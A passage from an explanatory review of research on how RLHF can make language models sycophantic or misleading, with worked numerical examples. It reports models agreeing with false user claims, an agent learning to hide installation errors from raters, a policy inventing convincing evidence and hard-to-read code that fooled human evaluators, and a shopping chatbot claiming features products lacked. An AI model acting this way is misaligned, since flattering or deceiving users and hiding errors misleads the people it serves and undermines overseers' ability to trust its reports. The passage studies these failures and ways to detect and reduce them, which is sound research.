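where both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. The formula follows from the reweighting rule. After training, the share of agreeing answers is E[A exp(βr)] / E[exp(βr)], and subtracting the starting share, E[A], leaves the covariance on top. Agreement increases if agreeing answers have the larger multipliers on average, and decreases if correcting answers do.

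For example, suppose a user says that 2100 will be a leap year, and the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time. Raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60 per cent of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model that predicts these choices exactly scores agreement higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If correcting answers score 0, the multipliers at β = 1 are 1.5 for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting ones. Their average is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15. The covariance between agreement and the multiplier is 0.45 − 0.3 × 1.15 = 0.105. Dividing by 1.15 gives about 0.09, so agreement rises from 30 to 39 per cent.

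| Strength of optimisation (β) | Weight of the KL penalty | Answers that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 96% |

Best-of-n also increases agreement. Since every agreeing answer in the example outscores every correcting one, the user gets a correction only if all n answers are corrections. With four answers, agreement reaches 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so the result would be the same if agreeing answers led by 0.01 instead of 0.41.

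The starting model's knowledge offers some protection. If the model agreed with the false claim only 1 per cent of the time, training at β = 5 would raise this to 7 per cent. For a given difference in average multipliers, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting share of agreeing answers, so training changes little when the starting model almost always agrees or almost always disagrees.

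When optimisation is weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues traced this condition to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can separate the two groups' rewards. The log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer, averaged across these pairs, equal the gap in average reward if ratings are unlimited and raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If raters don't follow it, the two quantities can have opposite signs, but a large enough bias among raters still produces a reward gap in the same direction.

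How often raters prefer agreement doesn't by itself determine whether optimisation will increase it. Suppose 80 per cent of agreeing answers are tactful, and raters prefer these to corrections 70 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent are grovelling, and raters prefer these only 2 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers win 56 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 3.89 = −0.10, so they score lower than corrections on average. Very light optimisation would therefore slightly reduce agreement. At β = 1, however, agreement rises from 30 to 44 per cent, because the policy drops the grovelling answers and gives more of the tactful ones.

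The reverse can happen if a few corrections score far above all other responses. Light optimisation may then favour agreement, while heavy optimisation favours those corrections. This might help explain why best-of-n reduced some kinds of sycophancy in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, where the reward model gave high scores to corrections with an explanation.

Sycophancy is a bias towards whatever the user believes, rather than towards one side of a debate. A reward model could therefore learn to score agreement more highly even if a developer collected equal numbers of prompts from believers and sceptics on some question.

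### How often reward models and raters favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such a preference is in practice, using factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken guess or an objection. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user's position and 64 that gave the facts. Three openly available reward models then scored all 128. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The rate was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

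The researchers then tested whether this tilt predicts how optimisation changes a model's answers. They applied best-of-n to a different language model, using the same reward model to choose among its answers. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

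On most prompts, these reward models scored the correcting answer higher than the agreeing one. Even the figure of 30 to 40 per cent may reflect more than a preference for agreement. For the agreeing answers, the researchers told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which may have made those answers sound warmer or more confident, and they did not control for length or tone. At least one prompt, which asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, contained no false belief. All three reward models were small by current standards. The experiment also involved no raters, so it can't show whether the reward models learned to prefer agreement from people.

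Records of people's choices suggest a mild preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade the answers in three large collections of human comparisons by how far each supported the user's claim, from strong challenge to explicit validation.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, leaving out ties |
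|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. Much of the preference came from cases in which the user was right and the answer should have agreed. But a weak preference can still have a large effect after optimisation. The preferences in the first two collections are close to the 60 per cent in the leap-year example. Even a 52.5 per cent preference, if it applied to false claims, would raise agreement in that example from 30 to 41 per cent at β = 5. The researchers did not train models on these comparisons, so they did not measure how much amplification would occur.

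The collections differed most when users were wrong. When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, raters in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment, raters preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often, by 2.3 points.

Who rates the answers may affect how sycophantic a reward model becomes. A rater may choose a supportive answer to be kind, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shared mistakes should be more common when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic reward models than independent rating does, but they have not tested it.

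The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture, because visitors to the site vote on answers to their own questions. But the three collections also differ in their prompts, instructions and choice of raters, and across all claims the margin in Chatbot Arena is slightly smaller than in Anthropic's data. In a proper test, both the prompt's author and independent raters would judge the same pairs of answers.

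### A penalty on agreement

If the reward model favours agreement by a known amount, a developer can subtract it. In the leap-year example, taking 0.41 off the reward of every agreeing answer gives agreeing and correcting answers the same score, so training leaves agreement at 30 per cent for any value of β. When scores vary within each group, the required penalty is

(1/β) · ln( m₁ / m₀ )

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. If the result is negative, no penalty is needed, because training already reduces agreement. Shapira and colleagues proved that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, while keeping it from agreeing with false claims more often than the starting model does.

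They have not tried the penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so a developer would probably use the same one for all prompts. That keeps average agreement from rising, but the penalty is too large for some prompts and too small for others.

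A larger difficulty is that the penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, which requires detecting both false claims and answers that agree with them. An answer can agree through what it leaves out or how it frames the question. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Fein and colleagues' failed correction showed that warranted agreement is hard to separate from sycophancy.

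The penalty also does not reduce the sycophancy the model started with. In the example, the model still endorses a false claim 30 per cent of the time.

### Sycophancy before preference training

How much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from reward models is disputed. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) tested whether models agreed with users' stated opinions on politics, philosophy or AI research. Large models did so before any RLHF, and RLHF neither increased nor removed the tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the AI research part of the test on OpenAI's base models, which are trained only to predict text. They showed little or no sycophancy, and only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

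*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that such disagreements arise partly because researchers measure different things. A model may defer to a claim in the prompt, or it may give a correct answer and then back down when the user objects. Yao and colleagues tested both on 13 saved versions of open models from five families, using multiple-choice questions.

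They also separated how strongly a claim moves a model from how firmly the model holds its answer. If a model gives the right answer three times the probability of a wrong one, and a user's claim cuts this ratio by a factor of five, the model changes its answer. If later training raises the initial ratio to 50, the same claim leaves it at 10 and the answer stays the same, although the model gives the claim just as much weight. Training after the base stage did make models much firmer, so counting only changed answers would make them look less deferential than they are.

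Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources but made the differences between them larger in most model families. Part of this apparent deference may just be an effect of repetition, because a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had at least half as much effect as the professor's statement.

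When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the researchers could test usually kept their answers. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even at equal levels of initial certainty. The effect was stronger when the user's reply suggested a wrong answer. Models with further training adopted the wrong suggestion on 61 to 100 per cent of questions when it came after their answer, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when it came before the question. Most of them gave up answers with high initial certainty nearly as readily as those with low certainty.

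This distinction explains some of the conflicting results, but not the disagreement between Perez and colleagues and nostalgebraist, who both tested opinions stated in the prompt. Base models may simply differ in how sycophantic they are. In their main tests, Yao and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered with a single letter without reasoning first.

Backing down can also have causes other than a reward model. In the Tülu 3 family, it was most common after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it increased at every training stage.

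Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found a similarly mixed picture in three families of open models. They used three tests to measure sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. The tests measured how often models abandoned correct answers, how often they echoed opinions, and how far they validated users in social dilemmas.

| Change during preference training, in percentage points | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
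|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Echoing opinions | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
| Validating users in social dilemmas | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was already at least 92 per cent of its later score. OLMo 3's largest increase in echoing opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning that used answers a program can check and involved no rater's approval.

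These results can still fit Shapira and colleagues' theory. Under that theory, preference training can reduce agreement, and changes should be small when a model already agrees nearly all the time. SmolLM3 echoed users' opinions 91.8 per cent of the time before preference training, which left little room for an increase. Yang and colleagues also found signs that the chosen answers in the preference data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones.

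Earlier preference training may also have contributed indirectly, because many of the supervised fine-tuning examples came from larger commercial models trained on human preferences. A small model could learn their sycophancy by imitating them. Yang and colleagues could not measure this effect. The three model families they studied also used DPO or a closely related method, with no separate reward model, so the results may not apply to a long reinforcement learning run against one.

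Agreement can also increase without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short description of the user before the question and measured how often 14 models agreed when they should not have. The rate rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

### Why users reward agreement

Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions, whereas users have a personal interest in being right, and experiments show that users like sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with people who gave advice, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.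 The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or did not. After eight rounds of conversation, those who had talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger there. Those who read an affirming reply felt 62 and 43 per cent more in the right, and were 28 and 21 per cent less willing to make amends.

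Participants nonetheless rated the affirming answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint of the same title, which covers two of the three experiments, that the affirming answers scored 9 per cent higher for quality. The difference was the same whether people discussed their own conflict or imagined someone else's, so there is no sign here that a personal stake strengthens the preference. However, the two experiments differed in other ways, and neither tested Shapira and colleagues' conjecture.

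After a single session, participants reported only what they intended to do, and the researchers did not track whether they came back. Even so, participants gave higher ratings to answers that left them with a worse understanding of their own behaviour. Training on such ratings would reward those answers. The best-known case in which short-term user preferences seem to have influenced training too much is the excessively flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

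### A flawed judge or an exaggerated prediction

One explanation for sycophancy is that the reward model accurately predicts the approval of raters who misjudge answers. Sharma and colleagues' raters sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood to the truth, and Cheng and colleagues' participants liked being told that they had behaved well. If this is the main cause, predicting approval more accurately will not help. Developers would need better judgments, for example from raters who have time and reference material to check an answer.

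Another explanation is that raters' preferences are mostly reasonable and training exaggerates them, which can happen when the reward model is fitted. In all three collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, raters tended to prefer agreement when the user's factual claim was true. A reward model that can't reliably distinguish true claims from false ones may learn to reward agreement in general, even where raters would not. Developers could reduce this by including more comparisons in which the user is wrong and the preferred answer corrects them.

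*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical version of the same confusion, in which a learner cannot represent the difference between approval and correctness. The learner agrees, receives approval, and takes this as evidence that agreeing was correct, so more feedback of the same kind never reveals the mistake. An ordinary policy need not hold such beliefs about its feedback, but any system that must learn about accuracy from approval alone faces a similar problem.

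Optimising the policy can also exaggerate the preference for agreement, even if the reward model is perfect. In the leap-year example, raters pick the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, but the policy gives it 96 per cent of the time at β = 10. Weaker optimisation or a penalty on agreement would reduce this exaggeration.

Both explanations apply in the example, because the raters' bias sets the direction of the change and optimisation determines its size. Evidence from real models suggests that neither accounts for all sycophancy. Raters' preference for agreement is modest in the published data, and small open models were already sycophantic before preference training. It is harder to say how much reward models add to sycophancy in the largest commercial systems, because their developers rarely publish versions from each stage of training.

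A policy can become sycophantic without tampering with the raters' preferences or the reward model. The raters preferred agreement before the policy wrote its first answer, and the reward model can stay frozen throughout training. Keeping the reward model on a separate machine would not change the score it gives to agreement. Decoupled approval wouldn't help either, because a supervisor who likes agreement will approve of it in whichever answer they judge.

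## Whether training on predicted approval also misleads the live rater

People sometimes approve a flattering answer that they could have recognised as wrong, and they also approve answers whose errors they can't detect. A policy trained on predictions of those approvals may get better at producing errors that look right. Even though no rater reads the policy's answers during training, those answers might then mislead live raters who miss the same errors as the reward model.

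### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what an agent did. An agent that installs software may run many commands, while the rater reads only a log of their output. The rater has to guess what happened, and judges the log by the average value of the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one seems. Write G(s) for the true value of a course of events s, and B(s | o) for the probability that the rater gives to s after seeing the log o. The apparent value of the log is then

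G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

where the sum runs over everything that might have happened. With unlimited comparisons, a reward model fitted to this rater's choices learns G_obs, up to a constant. It predicts the rater perfectly, so any harm comes from the rater's limited view and not from rater-model divergence.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. It can install the package normally, install it with a command that discards error messages, or skip the step. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell a skipped installation from a hidden failure.

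Suppose, for illustration, that a success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 because nobody knows to repair it, and skipping the step 0. Suppose also that half of all attempts succeed. A rater who finds no message thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure, and so values the lack of a message at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

| What the agent does | Average true value | Average apparent value |
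|---|---|---|
| Installs, showing errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs, hiding errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips the step | 0 | −1.0 |

Training on apparent value teaches the agent to hide errors, although showing them is better. Hiding them looks better to the rater unless the rater thinks that silence means a hidden failure at least 80 per cent of the time. Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if raters overestimate that policy more than they would overestimate the truly best policy, and if it also looks better to them than the best policy does.

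Their other example involves NumPy, a Python library, whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can make it print a long log instead, which the rater would rather not read. Suppose a success is worth 6, a skipped step is worth 0, and the long log lowers the value by 2. A rater who thinks silence is equally likely to mean a success or a skipped step values it at 3. The rater can see that a success with the long log is worth 4, so the agent learns to print the log, even though a silent success is worth 2 points more. This is overjustification, in which a policy corrects the rater's underestimate but achieves less true value by doing so.

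If the rater were more trusting, the agent would have no reason to write a long log. But the agent could also skip the installation and still get a nearly full score, because the rater would treat silence as almost certain success.

Lang and colleagues proved that RLHF with such raters leads to at least one of these failures whenever the best-looking policies and the truly best ones are different. Write J for a policy's average true value and J_obs for its average apparent value. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates what happened, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

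J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J grows. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both must happen.

The result assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that the rater doesn't know which policy the agent is following. A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would judge its average value correctly. In the CUDA example, such a rater would know that the agent always tries to install and hides its errors, so silence in the log must mean the installation failed. The apparent value of hiding errors would then fall to its true value, 0.5.

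Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, explains that they wanted to cover an agent that finds such behaviour by trial and error. Emmons compares the two failures to a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. The child might sweep dirt under the couch, or repeatedly carry a broom through the living room so that the parents notice.

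Hiding error messages is input tampering, which freezing the reward model doesn't prevent. But deceptive inflation also includes cases without tampering. An agent that skips the NumPy installation doesn't alter the log but takes advantage of what the log can't show, which is closer to gaming. Overjustification gives the rater accurate information, so it is wasteful but not deceptive.

### Modelling what the rater believes

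Lang and colleagues propose treating a rater's choice as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened, whereas ordinary RLHF treats it as a judgment of what did happen. In the NumPy example, a developer might know that the rater thinks silence has a 50 per cent chance of meaning success, and that skipping the step is worth 0. The developer could work out from the apparent value of 3 that a silent success is really worth 6. A policy trained on the corrected values would install the library without the long log.

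This doesn't always work, because different true values can produce the same choices. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so the rater's choices reveal only an average of the two cases. If the rater thinks both equally likely and the average is 6, the true values might be 6 and 6, or they might be 16 with errors hidden and −4 with errors shown. An agent trained on the second pair would hide its errors. No number of further comparisons would show which pair is right.

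Lang and colleagues tested the method with simulated raters in four versions of these examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while the method that modelled the raters' beliefs found it in three. It failed in the fourth because of the ambiguity just described. Their theory predicted the same ambiguity in one of the successes too, and they attributed that success to luck. They also proved that, where no ambiguity remains, a slightly wrong model of the rater's beliefs leads to only slightly wrong values.

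The method also requires knowing those beliefs, which is hard because they differ from person to person and nobody holds a belief about the entire state of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory of belief models further and proposes a way to use them in practice. As an alternative, Lang and colleagues suggest giving raters more information. Developers could pay for some ratings based on full information, or let raters question the policy about what it did, although raters would then need a way to get truthful replies.

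### A test with live evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether something like deceptive inflation occurs when real people judge a model's work. They trained language models with RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers, then asked people to judge the models' work before and after training.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

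The researchers used three reward signals. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programs. In a pilot study, their evaluators checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness. Two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, so the rule predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did.

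The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the reading answers and 10 university students with Python experience to judge the programs. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

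| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On these, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 points with the task's own reward model and by 18.3 points in programming. In the first setting, they ended up doing worse than chance.

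The evaluators' explanations suggest how this happened. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or relied on invented quotations that had little to do with the question. After training, it still invented evidence, but more convincingly, and its arguments consistently supported one answer. Its wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8 per cent of the tests in the dataset. The model's program from before training for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

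None of the evaluators' tests were used in training. The policy had learned to satisfy a simple stand-in for human checking, and the skill carried over to people who checked in a similar way. The worry about live raters depends on this overlap between their blind spots and those of the training signal.

The evaluators took at least as much care with programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and writing slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the effect wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

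As a control, the researchers trained models on true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The increase in wrong answers that evaluators accepted was also much smaller than after training on the flawed rewards. So reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make errors more convincing. In the reading task, the control didn't reward the model for better arguments, and many evaluators said they were unsure about its answers.

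The researchers also tried to catch wrong programs by looking at the model's internal activity. Their detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF.

### The missing stories

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard RLHF pipeline in which the misleading behaviour emerged unintentionally. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their copy of the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, on about 98 per cent of reading questions. They then checked the original code and found two problems with the reading task.

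The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so they could assess whether an argument sounded right but could not check it. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question. It classified 88.6 per cent of those in the training set and 86.4 per cent of those in the validation set as insufficient. For most questions, the policy could therefore only guess an answer and argue for it.

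They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, but gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can't handle texts that long, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before it answered, and instructed the reward model to look for evidence and distrust unverified quotations. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent. Predicted approval and true quality rose together, so there was no sign of reward hacking.

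To separate the effects of these changes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full text had contributed. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking here either. This run doesn't support their claim that the missing text alone caused the original reward hacking. The hacking went away even though the text was missing, so the new model or the new prompts must also matter.

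The rerun covered one of the three settings and included no human study. Chandna and colleagues had a small computing budget, and each run took eight high-end GPUs about three days. They measured how often the policy was right, but the original paper's most striking result was how often people believed it when it was wrong. After the corrected training, the policy still answered 28 per cent of questions wrongly, and nobody has tested whether those wrong answers had become more convincing.

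The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They also accept that, in general, optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that production systems trained on users' feedback have already shown this effect. They object that the experiment gives little evidence of how strong the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgments in the ordinary way.

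Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted on LessWrong in December 2025. They say they used flawed reward models by design, withholding the story to imitate a hurried rater, who can't check a long article either. They consider the effect on human evaluators unintended because they did not prompt the policy to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They also point out that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies without the computing power of the largest labs may face the same limits. They accept that people can disagree about what counts as intended, since intention is a matter of degree.

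Chandna and colleagues object, slightly too strongly, that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix on the training data does list the inputs without the story, but a reader of the main text would hardly guess that they exist, since it describes each example as a long passage with a question.

The reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the policy. Raters often can't check everything, as Lang and colleagues' theory assumes. But an experiment can imitate a weak rater without hiding the story from the policy. In their examples, the agent could have acted honestly and training taught it not to, whereas in the reading experiment the policy mostly had no honest way to improve.

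### When the policy has the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid that objection in *RLHS*, using experiments with shopping assistants. They gave a chatbot a table of three products and their features, while the customer could see at most the prices. The customer asked for a feature such as an 8K screen, talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy and then compared its service with another chatbot's. A larger language model played the customers whose preferences supplied the training data.

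The researchers measured the true value of each purchase separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the desired feature scored −1. A product with the feature scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest product that had it. As Llama 2 trained on these immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while average true value fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. In one conversation, the trained chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did.

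In *Machine Bullshit*, a later paper from the same group, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the information in the product table about the feature that the customer wanted. They then counted how often one such chatbot, based on Llama 3, said that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the table said | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
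| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability the model assigned to each claim being true. Training made these estimates only slightly worse, if at all. It mainly weakened the link between the estimates and what the chatbot told customers.

The chatbot had the facts and could have reported them, so a lack of information doesn't explain the false claims in the last row. But these experiments don't show that live raters believed those claims. The chatbots in both papers came from the same training project, which used language models as customers. The second paper's studies with 1,200 and 300 people only checked whether an automated judge classified misleading statements the way people would.

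*RLHS* also tests letting raters see the outcome before they rate. Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and letting customers come to harm would be wrong, so a language model simulates what happens next. The customer judges the service after learning, for example, that the television has no 8K screen. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising the customer's hopes. With this change, true value and satisfaction rose together. In an online study with real participants, training with hindsight also improved both their outcomes and their satisfaction. However, the simulator needs facts the rater lacks, so it would be hard to build one for questions nobody can answer.

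### What is left to reward

These experiments differ in whether the evaluator could check an answer and whether the policy could make it more accurate. Suppose that an answer's score is

a × (correctness) + b × (persuasiveness)

where a is large if the evaluator can check the facts and close to zero if not. In the original reading experiment, the reward model had no story, so a was close to zero. The policy could rarely find the right answer either, so it could not have earned much from correctness even if a had been large. In the shopping experiments, the chatbot had the facts but the customer could not check them. In the programming experiment, the reward checked a little of the truth through two simple tests, and the policy learned to pass simple tests. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, being right became the easier way to a high score, and the policy took it.

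When neither the rater nor the reward model can check the facts, training rewards persuasiveness. The dispute over the reading task doesn't undermine this conclusion, because the critics' explanation of the original result relies on it. It is less certain how often raters and reward models in ordinary RLHF are unable to check the facts. A paid rater can usually check two short answers to a familiar question, but often can't check a long program in ten minutes, or an agent's work from the agent's report alone.

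Evidence from outside RLHF shows that people can find less accurate text more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Further training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and different prompts up to 27 per cent. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also systematically reduced accuracy. The researchers had trained some of the models to persuade, so the study doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect. It also measured changes in political opinion rather than approval of wrong answers.

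The missing experiment would repeat the corrected reading task with live evaluators and examine only the answers the policy still gets wrong. If people accepted those answers more often after training, RLHF would be making errors more convincing while also making them rarer. A developer who relied on ordinary ratings would probably not notice, because accuracy and approval would both be rising.

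## When new ratings and user feedback flow back into training

Developers usually train a policy in several rounds. As training moves the policy away from the answers its reward model learned from, developers collect ratings of the new answers, fit another reward model and train the policy again. Some companies also train on what users do after reading an answer.

The new ratings make the reward model more accurate, but they may come from people who have been reading the policy's answers for months. Those answers can therefore affect the ratings used to retrain the reward model, which then scores the next version of the policy.

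### From one version's answers to the next version's reward

Suppose a chatbot agrees with people a little too readily. A rater judges its answers for a month and gets used to the tone. When the developer collects new comparisons, the rater picks the agreeing answer more often than before. The new reward model learns this preference accurately and rewards agreement more than the old one did. The next chatbot, trained with this reward model, agrees even more readily, and the rater then starts judging its answers.

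How fast this builds up depends on how much the raters change and where each round of training starts. In the example of the user who thinks 2100 will be a leap year, the original model agrees 30 per cent of the time, raters prefer agreement 60 per cent of the time, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. In later rounds, the raters either stay at 60 per cent or, influenced by what they have read, move to 70 and then 80 per cent. The developer either restarts each round from the original model or continues from the last policy.

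| Raters | Each round starts from | Agreement after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original model | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Unchanged | Last policy | 39% | 49% | 59% |
| Influenced | Original model | 39% | 50% | 63% |
| Influenced | Last policy | 39% | 60% | 86% |

Agreement rises in the second row although nobody has influenced anyone, so growing sycophancy from version to version doesn't prove feedback tampering. It also rises in the third row, even though the developer discards the policy each time, because the influence reaches the reward model through the raters.

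No single round of training rewards the policy for changing a rater. But a habit that happens to make raters more lenient will score better in the next round, so later versions will have more of it. This can happen without the policy planning for later rounds, though a policy that understood the process might do so. The same selection across model versions occurs when a developer tries several finished candidates on users and releases the one users like best. A candidate that wins people over has an advantage in such a test even if its own training never rewarded that.

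The way developers collect feedback affects which kinds of influence on raters can change the results. When a rater compares two answers, general generosity favors neither, so it cancels out, as it does in decoupled approval. In an A/B test, each group of users gets a different version, so a version that puts its users in a good mood may get more thumbs-up for everything it writes.

### Four rounds with a rater who cannot change

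*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured the effect of fresh ratings when the policy cannot influence the rater. The rater was a fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters, like the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the fixed model picked the better of each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps.

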